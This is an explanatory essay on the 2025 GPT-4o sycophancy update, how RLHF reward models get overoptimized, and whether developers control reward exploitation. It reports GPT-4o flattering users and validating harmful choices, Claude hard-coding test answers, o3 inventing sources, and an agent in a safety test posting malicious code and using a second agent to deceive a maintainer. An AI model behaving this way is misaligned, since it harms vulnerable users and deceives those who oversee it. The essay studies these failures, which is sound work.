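# The 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and whether reward exploitation is under control

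## How reward models train a chatbot, and the claim that their exploitation is under control

GPT-4o is a language model that the American company OpenAI introduced in its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter its users and agree with them to excess. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI went back to the earlier version within days. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the likely causes included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

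The episode matters beyond ChatGPT because developers commonly shape chatbots' behavior the same way, by training them to raise a score. A model can sometimes raise the score without doing what the developer meant the score to measure. How well developers now control this is disputed, and the GPT-4o update is one of the few cases in which a large company has described such a failure in a product.

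### From text predictor to assistant

A chatbot begins as a base model, a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can continue a document fluently, but it has no settled habit of answering questions, admitting ignorance or declining dangerous requests. Developers train these habits into the model in a later stage called post-training. The best-known part of this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the method an important tool for deploying the latest systems.

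Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts and good responses written by people or other models, then trains the base model to imitate the responses. But good examples are expensive to write, and imitation teaches the model little about which of two passable answers is better. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and RLHF turns these comparisons into a training score.

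The developer shows labellers a prompt x with two responses, y and y′, and records which one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, then learns to give each response a number, r(x, y), so that the differences between numbers match the recorded choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out along with the rest of the pipeline:

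P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between the scores and has no term for truth or the user's welfare. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If labellers tend to pick the more flattering of two answers, a reward model that fits their choices well will score flattery higher.

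Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Left to itself, this process can carry the model a long way from where it started, into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for drift, so that training maximises

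average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities over responses differ. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as π puts more weight on responses that π₀ would rarely produce. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π₀.

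For a fixed reward, the best solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, and the reward model scores A one point higher. With λ = 1, training raises A to about 40%. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.25, training raises A to about 93%, even though the reward model's scores are the same.

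Commercial pipelines are more complicated than this. OpenAI, for example, combines reward signals from several sources, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

### Proxy, true objective and overoptimization

The score that training raises is a proxy for the developer's true objective, which is answers that are correct, useful and good for the reader. Reward exploitation means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the true objective. Its most damaging form is overoptimization, in which training optimizes the proxy so heavily that the true objective falls while the proxy keeps rising.

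Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF that overoptimization differs from the more familiar problem of overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, so testing it on held-out examples reveals the problem. An overoptimized model earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones. The reward itself is the flawed measure, so using it to score the model on new data won't reveal the problem.

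The standard picture of this problem comes from an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers wanted to track the true objective while training raised the proxy score, but collecting human judgements at every step would have cost too much. Instead, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher in each pair as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy alone and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

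They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which changes nothing inside the language model: it draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the proxy score climbed. The gold score climbed with it at first, then flattened, then fell. Two curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

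The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far optimization has moved the responses. The starting model's own gold score counts as zero. The constant a reflects how much real improvement each step away from the start brings, and b how quickly exploitation eats into it. A little calculus shows where the trouble begins. Under best-of-n the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. Neither curve levels off at a safe height. (The second cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues note.)

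The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions still held when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues discuss two reasons why the gold score falls short of the proxy. The first is noise in the reward model, which causes optimization to favor some responses that the model overrates by chance. Under their simplest assumptions, this noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy but never makes it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second reason, which is that optimization produces responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. In their example, a reward model trained on comparisons in which the longer answer was always better may keep rewarding length well past the point where extra words help.

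Several of their results are reassuring. Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data improved gold scores, and a larger language model did not overoptimize more than a smaller one, although they tried only two sizes. The KL penalty helped less than one might hope, because in their runs the gold score depended on how far the model had drifted from its starting point, whatever the penalty. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping the training early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

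Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts stand in for the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the drift allowed, measured as KL divergence. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%, and drift beyond roughly log M adds risk without adding benefit.

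The 2022 paper acknowledges a limitation that bears directly on sycophancy. Its experiment measured the gap between a proxy reward model and the source of its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. This second gap can open when, for instance, labellers choose an answer that only appears to meet their intent. It could not arise in the experiment because the gold model was right by definition, but it can arise with human labels. If the people who supply the judgements like flattery, a reward model that predicts their judgements perfectly will reward flattery too, and a chart of "human preference" against training time may show no downturn.

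### What sycophancy is, and why it can earn reward

Sycophancy covers several behaviours that are easily confused. The simplest is agreeing with a factual error. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asserts that 18 − 12 = 5 and a model that agrees. The paper counts this as sycophantic only if the model answers 6 to a neutral version of the question, because otherwise the model may simply not know the answer. If the user had claimed 6, the same reply would have been genuine agreement.

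*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether the model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how highly it rates the position, the work or the person. A model can call the user brilliant whether its answer is right or wrong. Most of the excessive praise in the study was for things users had produced. Calling a weak business plan superb doesn't contradict any fact that a quiz could check.

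*ELEPHANT* (2025) tests models for socially deferential behaviour. One of its measures is emotional validation, which is language that reassures users and empathises with their feelings. Cheng and colleagues included it because, they argue, comfort without any critique may encourage emotional dependence. The test also counts accepting the user's framing. For example, someone narrowly missed by a car asks how to become more fearless, and the model offers tips without suggesting that the fear might be sensible.

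Validation is the hardest of these to score, because much of it is appropriate. It becomes sycophancy when it replaces something the user needed to hear. *FIGS* (2026), a later test, criticises *ELEPHANT* because its validation scorer flags any acknowledgement of feeling, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. Deliberately cold replies pass *ELEPHANT* easily, though most of them fail the *FIGS* check for well-judged validation.

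Vennemeyer and colleagues also found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise in the internal activations of several open models. By adding or subtracting one direction, they could strengthen or weaken that behaviour and leave the others almost unchanged. Training a model to stop endorsing false sums may therefore do little to reduce its flattery, and a test for one of these behaviours is weak evidence about the other.

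The evidence suggests that sycophancy earns reward partly because people like it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from a public set of human preference data released by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 described each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness was rewarded too. When the researchers optimized responses against the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

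In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta asked whether people prefer agreement even when it is wrong. They graded responses from three preference datasets for how far each sided with the user, and separately judged whether the user's claim deserved support. Preferred responses were more agreeable than rejected ones only slightly more often than they were less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (where users vote between two models' answers), and 1.5 in Community Alignment (which drew on annotators in five countries). Much of the effect came from cases where the user was right.

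There was one large exception to these averages. When users made invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts, the more agreeable answer was favoured by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but disfavoured by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to who the judges are and what task they are given. Chatbot Arena voters are ordinary users reacting to answers in their own conversations, much like someone clicking a thumbs-up in ChatGPT. John Schulman, one of the three researchers behind the 2022 experiment, similarly suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply (quoted in Lambert, 2025, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*).

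So preference data has a weak overall bias towards agreement, which is stronger for certain users and topics. Optimization can amplify even a weak bias, as the example of answers A and B showed, but the claim that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter is too strong.

### The claim that exploitation is under control

Chatbot developers know that reward models are imperfect. Optimists argue that developers understand reward exploitation well enough to manage it with the KL penalty and three other remedies.

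Reward model refresh means retraining the reward model on new judgements of the current model's responses. As training makes those responses less like the ones the reward model learned from, its scores become unreliable, and new comparisons provide the missing data. Gao and colleagues used their own curve to estimate that splitting a run into k stages, with a new reward model at each, adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. On the same assumptions, the peak moves k times further out. They had not tested those assumptions, and the estimate must fail once the stages become short enough.

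A reward model ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores the developer combines, for example by taking the lowest. A response that exploits a quirk of one model then gains little unless the others share the quirk. The method depends on the models making different mistakes, but models trained on the same labels may make the same ones.

A rubric judge is a language model that scores responses against written criteria and supplies the scores as rewards. The developer can specify that a good answer corrects false beliefs, instead of hoping that the chatbot learns this from thousands of clicks. The judge's score is still a proxy, and the criteria can be flawed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that rubrics stressing values such as supportiveness can reward agreement.

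Refreshing the reward model with new judgements and using an ensemble of reward models mainly address the gap between the reward model and the people whose judgements it predicts. If those people prefer to hear that they are right, the new judgements will reflect the same preference, and all the models in the ensemble will reward it. Of the three methods, only the rubric judge offers a direct way to overrule what users or labellers like.

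Researchers claim less for these methods in print than the phrase "under control" suggests. Gao and colleagues recommend fresh feedback "to mitigate overoptimization". Aouad and colleagues write that ensembles "can mitigate" its effects, and describe keeping a model within a fixed distance of its starting point as a consensus recipe. Two ensemble studies listed in the bibliography of *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) have equally cautious titles, which state that ensembles "help mitigate overoptimization" and "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", another name for reward exploitation. The strongest wording is in that 2024 paper's own subtitle, which describes alignment "without Overoptimization", but the paper proposes a different kind of drift penalty rather than any of the three remedies.

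Practitioners are similarly cautious. OpenAI says that each of its reward signals "has its quirks". Lambert, who names the KL penalty as the main control used in practice, expects that RLHF "will never fully be solved". But he is impressed that failures like the GPT-4o update do not happen more often, given how little developers can measure.

As that last remark suggests, the best argument for the optimistic view is what companies have done in practice. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, each with new post-training. Companies could hardly work at that pace if every round of optimization ended in the collapse that the 2022 curves describe. The claim under test is therefore more a working assumption implied by routine releases than a thesis that any of these sources defends. The assumption is that with reward model refresh, ensembles and rubric judges, developers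 can keep reward exploitation small enough for routine production use.

This wording allows for some exploitation in every model, so a single flattering answer or a slightly sycophantic release does not refute the claim. A large failure in a widely used product is stronger evidence against it. How strong depends on whether the remedies were in place when the failure happened, and on whether the reward model had predicted what users liked incorrectly or accurately.

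## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI had signs of trouble before it released the April update. In March 2025 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman passed the emails to several senior colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later described the subject of the emails as "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

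The emails became public in November, when Hill and Valentino-DeVries published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), an investigation for The New York Times. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Their account of what happened inside the company is the most detailed, and it differs in places from what OpenAI wrote at the time.

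### How OpenAI arrived at HH

By April 2025, the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had come to treat the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure. For the next update to GPT-4o, engineers trained many versions of the model, each with a slightly different recipe. They wanted to improve the model in science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They were also working on memory, which lets ChatGPT use earlier conversations in later ones.

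The company narrowed the versions to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. It then ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets a new model and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

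User approval therefore probably shaped HH twice, first as a reward in training and then when OpenAI chose among the finished candidates. That choice resembles the best-of-n sampling in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, except that OpenAI was choosing among whole models rather than single responses. Picking the best of a handful is weak optimization compared with reinforcement learning, but here both favored what users approved of.

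Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which in-house experts try out a candidate model in open-ended use. A team member told the reporters that HH felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on 24 April and finishing the next day.

OpenAI expected users to notice little. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* lists better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on 26 April that he had almost immediately conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattery,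 and promised a fix.

### What users saw

Complaints spread over the weekend, mostly on X and Reddit, and many users attached screenshots. The most famous complaint concerned a joke business plan to sell "shit on a stick". ChatGPT advised the user to invest $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes part of the reply. ChatGPT wrote, "It's not just smart — it's genius," before praising the user's grasp of production, safety and marketing.

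Other replies could have done serious harm. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reported that when one user said he was going to stop taking his medication, ChatGPT's answer began "I am so proud of you". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a similar case in which the user also claimed to hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a third user, who was pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

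The reply about the business plan is sycophantic praise, and the others mainly validate a feeling or a decision, so a test of whether the model agrees with factual errors could have missed them all.

The screenshots show what HH could produce but not how often it did so, because users shared the most outrageous replies they could get, and some of them set out to provoke the model. OpenAI's longer account is better evidence that the problem was general. The company accepted that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", and that besides flattering people the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

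The flattery was also easier to notice because it was crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from AI, argued that week that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". VentureBeat quoted his prediction that later systems would flatter more skilfully. If he is right, public complaints are a poor guide to how common sycophancy is, because people mostly complain about the clumsy cases.

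### The patch and the rollback

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. A company can rewrite these instructions in minutes, faster than it can retrain a model or replace it for hundreds of millions of users. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

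OpenAI said it began the rollback on 28 April, and free users got the older model first. On Tuesday 29 April, Altman said the rollback was complete for them and that paying users would follow. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that everyone was on the older version by late that day. News reports that date the rollback to 29 April therefore refer to its completion.

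The first public explanation came with the Sunday patch and turned out to be misleading. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had launched the update "with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. Willison asked whether anyone had copies of the prompt from before and after the patch, and learned that a well-known jailbreaker (someone who tricks chatbots into breaking their rules) had extracted both. The older prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

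A later note to *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI ruled out the system prompt sentence that had seemed to cause the sycophancy. Other observers had told Willison that the sentence was in the prompt long before 24 April. If so, it can't by itself explain a change that began that day, although a model newly trained to please might have followed it more zealously.

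Others also doubted that a prompt could cure the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said that once training has made a model sycophantic, the sycophancy is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and instructions can't simply switch it off. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, also called system prompts too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully. OpenAI claimed only that the Sunday patch reduced much of the harm while the company replaced the model.

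### Two explanations in four days

OpenAI published two accounts of the cause. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and explains it in a couple of sentences. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, so the model drifted towards responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It presented thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a routine part of training and did not mention a new reward, an A/B test or doubts among its testers. Willison found the post "relatively thin", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called the explanation "paper thin".

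In a question-and-answer session on Reddit hours after the rollback, Jang said that nobody had intended the behaviour, that small shifts in training can have outsized effects, and that giving too much weight to short-term signals such as thumbs-up clicks had been a mistake. Sources disagree about what she meant by her best-known remark, that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance", so it is weak evidence about the cause of the April fault. Franzen (2025), in *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, and Georgetown Law both took it to refer to the use of user feedback. VentureBeat's report of the session connects it to earlier efforts to reduce false answers, which had made models hedge compulsively.

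OpenAI's second post, of 2 May, is the main source for claims about what caused the sycophancy. In it, OpenAI explains that staff test many small adjustments to training separately, combine them in one model, and then evaluate that model for launch. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others". Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

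The company then gives one example, a new reward signal built from users' clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In its central claim, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", so OpenAI says it "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

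OpenAI states as fact that it added the new reward and that the changes had looked good individually. The rest is its best guess one week after launch. It suggests that an existing restraint on sycophancy weakened and that the new reward itself favored agreement. Either could raise sycophancy without the other, and OpenAI did not estimate how much each contributed.

OpenAI also does not explain how changes to memory or fresher data would reduce a reward's influence. Adding another reward can easily do this, because the model's total score then depends on something else as well, but memory and fresher data are not rewards. Fresher data might, for instance, have altered the responses that the model tended to produce before reinforcement learning began, but that is speculation.

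The two posts also explain the fault differently. On 29 April, OpenAI said that users' immediate reactions had been a bad guide to what would satisfy them later, and promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". On 2 May, it blamed the balance among several rewards, one of which had been restraining the others. The explanations are compatible, but they suggest different repairs. A developer who accepts the first would look for a better measure of what users like, while one who accepts the second would protect whatever part of the reward does not depend on users liking the answer.

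It is also unclear whether OpenAI's use of the click data was new. Willison was surprised that, according to the second post, OpenAI seemed to be using clicks in this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. The first post, however, describes clicks as part of normal practice. OpenAI may previously have used them for something else, such as choosing training examples, and made them a separate reward only in April, but it has not said so.

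Later accounts are more confident about the cause than OpenAI was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams examined HH's ingredients and "discovered the culprit", which was that OpenAI "had weighted too heavily the ChatGPT exchanges that users liked". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes the fault to overtraining on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law calls it a case of reward hacking. Franzen was more careful and noted that OpenAI had not blamed the thumbs data alone.

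The Times version deserves some weight, because the reporters had sources inside the company and six more months of hindsight. It may reflect a firmer conclusion that staff reached after 2 May. But the article names no source for that sentence and describes no experiment behind it. The wording also fits more than one technique, since a developer can give liked exchanges extra weight through a reward or by including more of them in the training data. The single-cause explanation is plausible and consistent with what Jang said, but the public evidence for it is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests.

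### How clearly staff had named the problem

The sources conflict most sharply over what people at OpenAI knew before launch. In its second post, the company acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but maintained that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Some expert testers had worried more about a change in tone and style, and some had said that the model "felt" slightly off. By this account, OpenAI weighed testers' vague unease against good test results and launched because the users who had tried the model liked it.

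Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, according to three employees, the Model Behavior team set up an internal Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. They place this before the decision to release, and write that the team found HH too validating and too eager to keep people talking.

Both accounts could be true if testers wrote "tone" in their formal feedback while colleagues used the word "sycophancy" on Slack. In that case, OpenAI's sentence is accurate but leaves out the more important fact. The employees, speaking months after the scandal, may also have remembered their early doubts as clearer than they were. This is less likely because three people remembered the same channel, and Altman's quick admission that the model "glazes too much" suggests the problem was not hard to diagnose. OpenAI also had a strong reason to describe the warnings as vague, so on balance the Times account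 is more credible on this point.

The difference affects what we can conclude from the episode about whether reward exploitation is under control. If no one had recognized the behaviour, OpenAI lacked a way to detect it, but if a specialist team had already identified it, the company gave usage figures more weight than the team's judgement.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, already stated that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". Reward exploitation can be hard to establish when a developer has never said what its true objective is, but in this case OpenAI had written down the relevant part, and HH departed from it.

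### The restored version, GG

Reports differ on which model OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the staff's name for a version from late March 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024.

OpenAI's release notes mostly settle the matter in GG's favour. In the 29 April entry, the company says it had "reverted the most recent update", and the last GPT-4o update listed before April's is dated 27 March. Going back to November would have meant undoing the January and March updates as well. The confusion may have come from the model names OpenAI uses for outside developers. It had released the March version to them only under a general label for the latest ChatGPT model and had not yet given it a dated name, so someone looking for the previous dated version could easily have found November's.

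The restored model, GG, was also sycophantic. By Monday 28 April Altman had written that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", which covers the March version as well as HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also conclude that GG was sycophantic, and report that OpenAI went back no further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The first post promised users "more balanced behavior", but GG could be more balanced than HH and still be too flattering.

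This weakens the simplest explanation of the episode. If OpenAI first used clicks as a separate reward in the April update, that reward cannot have caused the sycophancy in GG. Something else in its training had already produced the sycophancy, and the primary reward signal had not prevented it. "Holding sycophancy in check" could then only mean keeping it below the level that caused a public outcry.

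The March emails may be evidence that the problem began even earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not give the emails' exact dates, but GG came out on 27 March and the release notes list no other GPT-4o update between 29 January and then, so any emails that arrived earlier in March concerned an older model. The emails were anecdotes about unusual conversations, not measurements of sycophancy, so they can't establish when the problem began. Mowshowitz also thought that the pattern was old and that the April update had made it much worse.

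The rollback also did not end the reports of harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. They also describe the chatbot acting as an echo chamber for some people throughout the spring and summer. The cases do not prove that sycophancy caused the crises. It would also be a mistake to attribute the crises to HH, the update that OpenAI withdrew, because HH was fully available for only about four days and the default model for much of the spring and summer was GG or a close successor.

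Altman's remark was a casual post, and no published test compares GG with HH or with earlier versions. The evidence that GG was sycophantic is strong enough to cast doubt on the click reward as the sole cause, but too weak to show how much of HH's behaviour was new.

### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not released the weights it gave to the user-feedback signal, the primary reward signal and its other reward signals, and it has never explained what the primary reward signal consists of. Readers therefore can't tell whether user feedback made up a large or small part of HH's reward.

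OpenAI has also published no ablations, in which researchers retrain a model with one ingredient left out to see what changes. A version of HH without the click reward, another without the memory changes and a third without the fresher data would show whether one ingredient or only the combination caused the sycophancy. OpenAI may have run such tests in the days after the rollback, when, according to the Times, its teams went through the ingredients of HH.

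Third, OpenAI's explanation omits any sycophancy score for HH, GG or the versions before them. OpenAI had no score on 24 April because its launch process did not include a sycophancy test, but it could have measured the models afterwards. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed other open questions: how the update performed on OpenAI's internal benchmarks, what result a model needed for release, who approved the launch, and how OpenAI checked that its corrections worked.

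Some of this may yet come out through the courts or regulators. On 12 June 2026, a bipartisan group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on model sycophancy, child safety, health data, advertising and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that OpenAI said it was cooperating "constructively". But investigators do not always publish what they collect, and training records would be useful here only if they show what happened to sycophancy when OpenAI changed one reward at a time.

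## Three readings of the episode

People who accept roughly these facts have drawn three different lessons. The persistence reading is that reward exploitation survives even at a leading laboratory with several reward signals and several layers of checks. The error reading, held by OpenAI and a number of commentators, is that the company made a mistake in weighting and testing, of a kind that engineers routinely find and fix. The target reading is that training produced what OpenAI had chosen to pursue, and that the fault lay in this choice rather than in the optimization.

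The episode is strong evidence against the claim that developers have reward exploitation under control if the persistence reading is right, but weak evidence if the error reading is right. On the target reading, the claim could be true and still offer little comfort, because a developer can control a reward very well and choose the wrong target for it. Advocates of these views presented them informally, in blog posts and interviews, so the numbered premises are reconstructions.

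### Reward exploitation survives mature pipelines

Lambert, who trains models at the Allen Institute for AI, gives the most technical version of the persistence reading. He infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' clicks, and he thinks it was "too easy to over-optimize against". He writes that reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one", meaning it raises whichever score is easiest to raise. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*, he said the click reward had overpowered the other signals.

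"Always" is too strong, because training raises the weighted total of the rewards, and a developer can make an easy reward unimportant by giving it a small weight. "Overpowered" also goes further than OpenAI, which said only that several changes together had weakened its primary reward signal. But a milder premise is enough for Lambert's argument. If flattery is an easy way to raise one of the rewards, training will tend to produce it unless another reward penalizes it.

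Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He regarded this mismatch as a side effect of how developers train models to be helpful and controllable, and said nobody can yet fully prevent it. He also warned that training a model not to flatter may teach it only "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". In the same article, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford University, said that fully addressing sycophancy would probably take substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

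The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued more broadly that each new reward can disturb a balance on which earlier fixes depend, so a solved problem may come back. He noticed that OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy but did not promise to stop using clicks as a reward, and he asked what would happen with the next fault that nobody had written a test for. He also grouped GPT-4o with similar cases from early 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made programs pass their tests by writing the expected answers into the code, and OpenAI's o3 made up sources. He argued that developers can avoid training tasks that reward such cheating, but that this gets harder as the tasks multiply and the models get better at finding loopholes.

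At full strength, the argument runs as follows.

1. A reward built from people's reactions only approximates what the developer wants, and reinforcement learning tends to find the cheapest ways of raising it.
2. OpenAI, a leading laboratory, trained the April update on several reward signals and checked it with offline evaluations, hands-on testing and A/B tests.
3. The model nevertheless learned to flatter people, which OpenAI's own Model Spec told it not to do, and OpenAI released it.
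4. OpenAI's pipeline was mature, in the sense that it contained the defences on which careful developers now rely.

Therefore, reward exploitation survives mature pipelines, and developers do not have it under control.

The argument depends most on premise 4. OpenAI gave it some support by admitting that it had missed the problem even with "what we thought were all the right ingredients in place". But the ingredients OpenAI listed were A/B tests, offline evaluations and expert reviews, which all check a finished model. A pipeline can have many such checks and still lack any special protection for the reward itself, such as a reward model ensemble or regular retraining on fresh judgements.

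Lambert's own account also counts against the premise. He writes that OpenAI added complexity to its training faster than it extended its evaluations, and that it took a risk by "training directly on user data without sufficient controls in place". If so, even an optimist would have expected trouble. A failure caused by carelessness mainly reflects on the company, and is less worrying for everyone else who trains models this way than a failure despite every reasonable precaution.

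A week after the rollback, Adler agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, but called the missing tests "only part of the story". He asked what such tests would have shown, and whether preventing misbehaviour might be "way harder than today's world can manage". The lack of tests explains why OpenAI didn't measure the sycophancy, but it doesn't explain why training produced it or show that anyone would have known how to remove it without losing the improvements that came with it.

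The wider worry has grown since then. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, spoke in Toronto alongside Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that they called RLHF a temporary band-aid, because it gives models an incentive to score highly rather than to help people, and warned that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, not GPT-4o. During a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share software. It then set up a second agent, posing as a user of the software, to persuade the human maintainer that the code was acceptable. This deception is much more serious than flattery, but Field does not trace it to any particular training reward.

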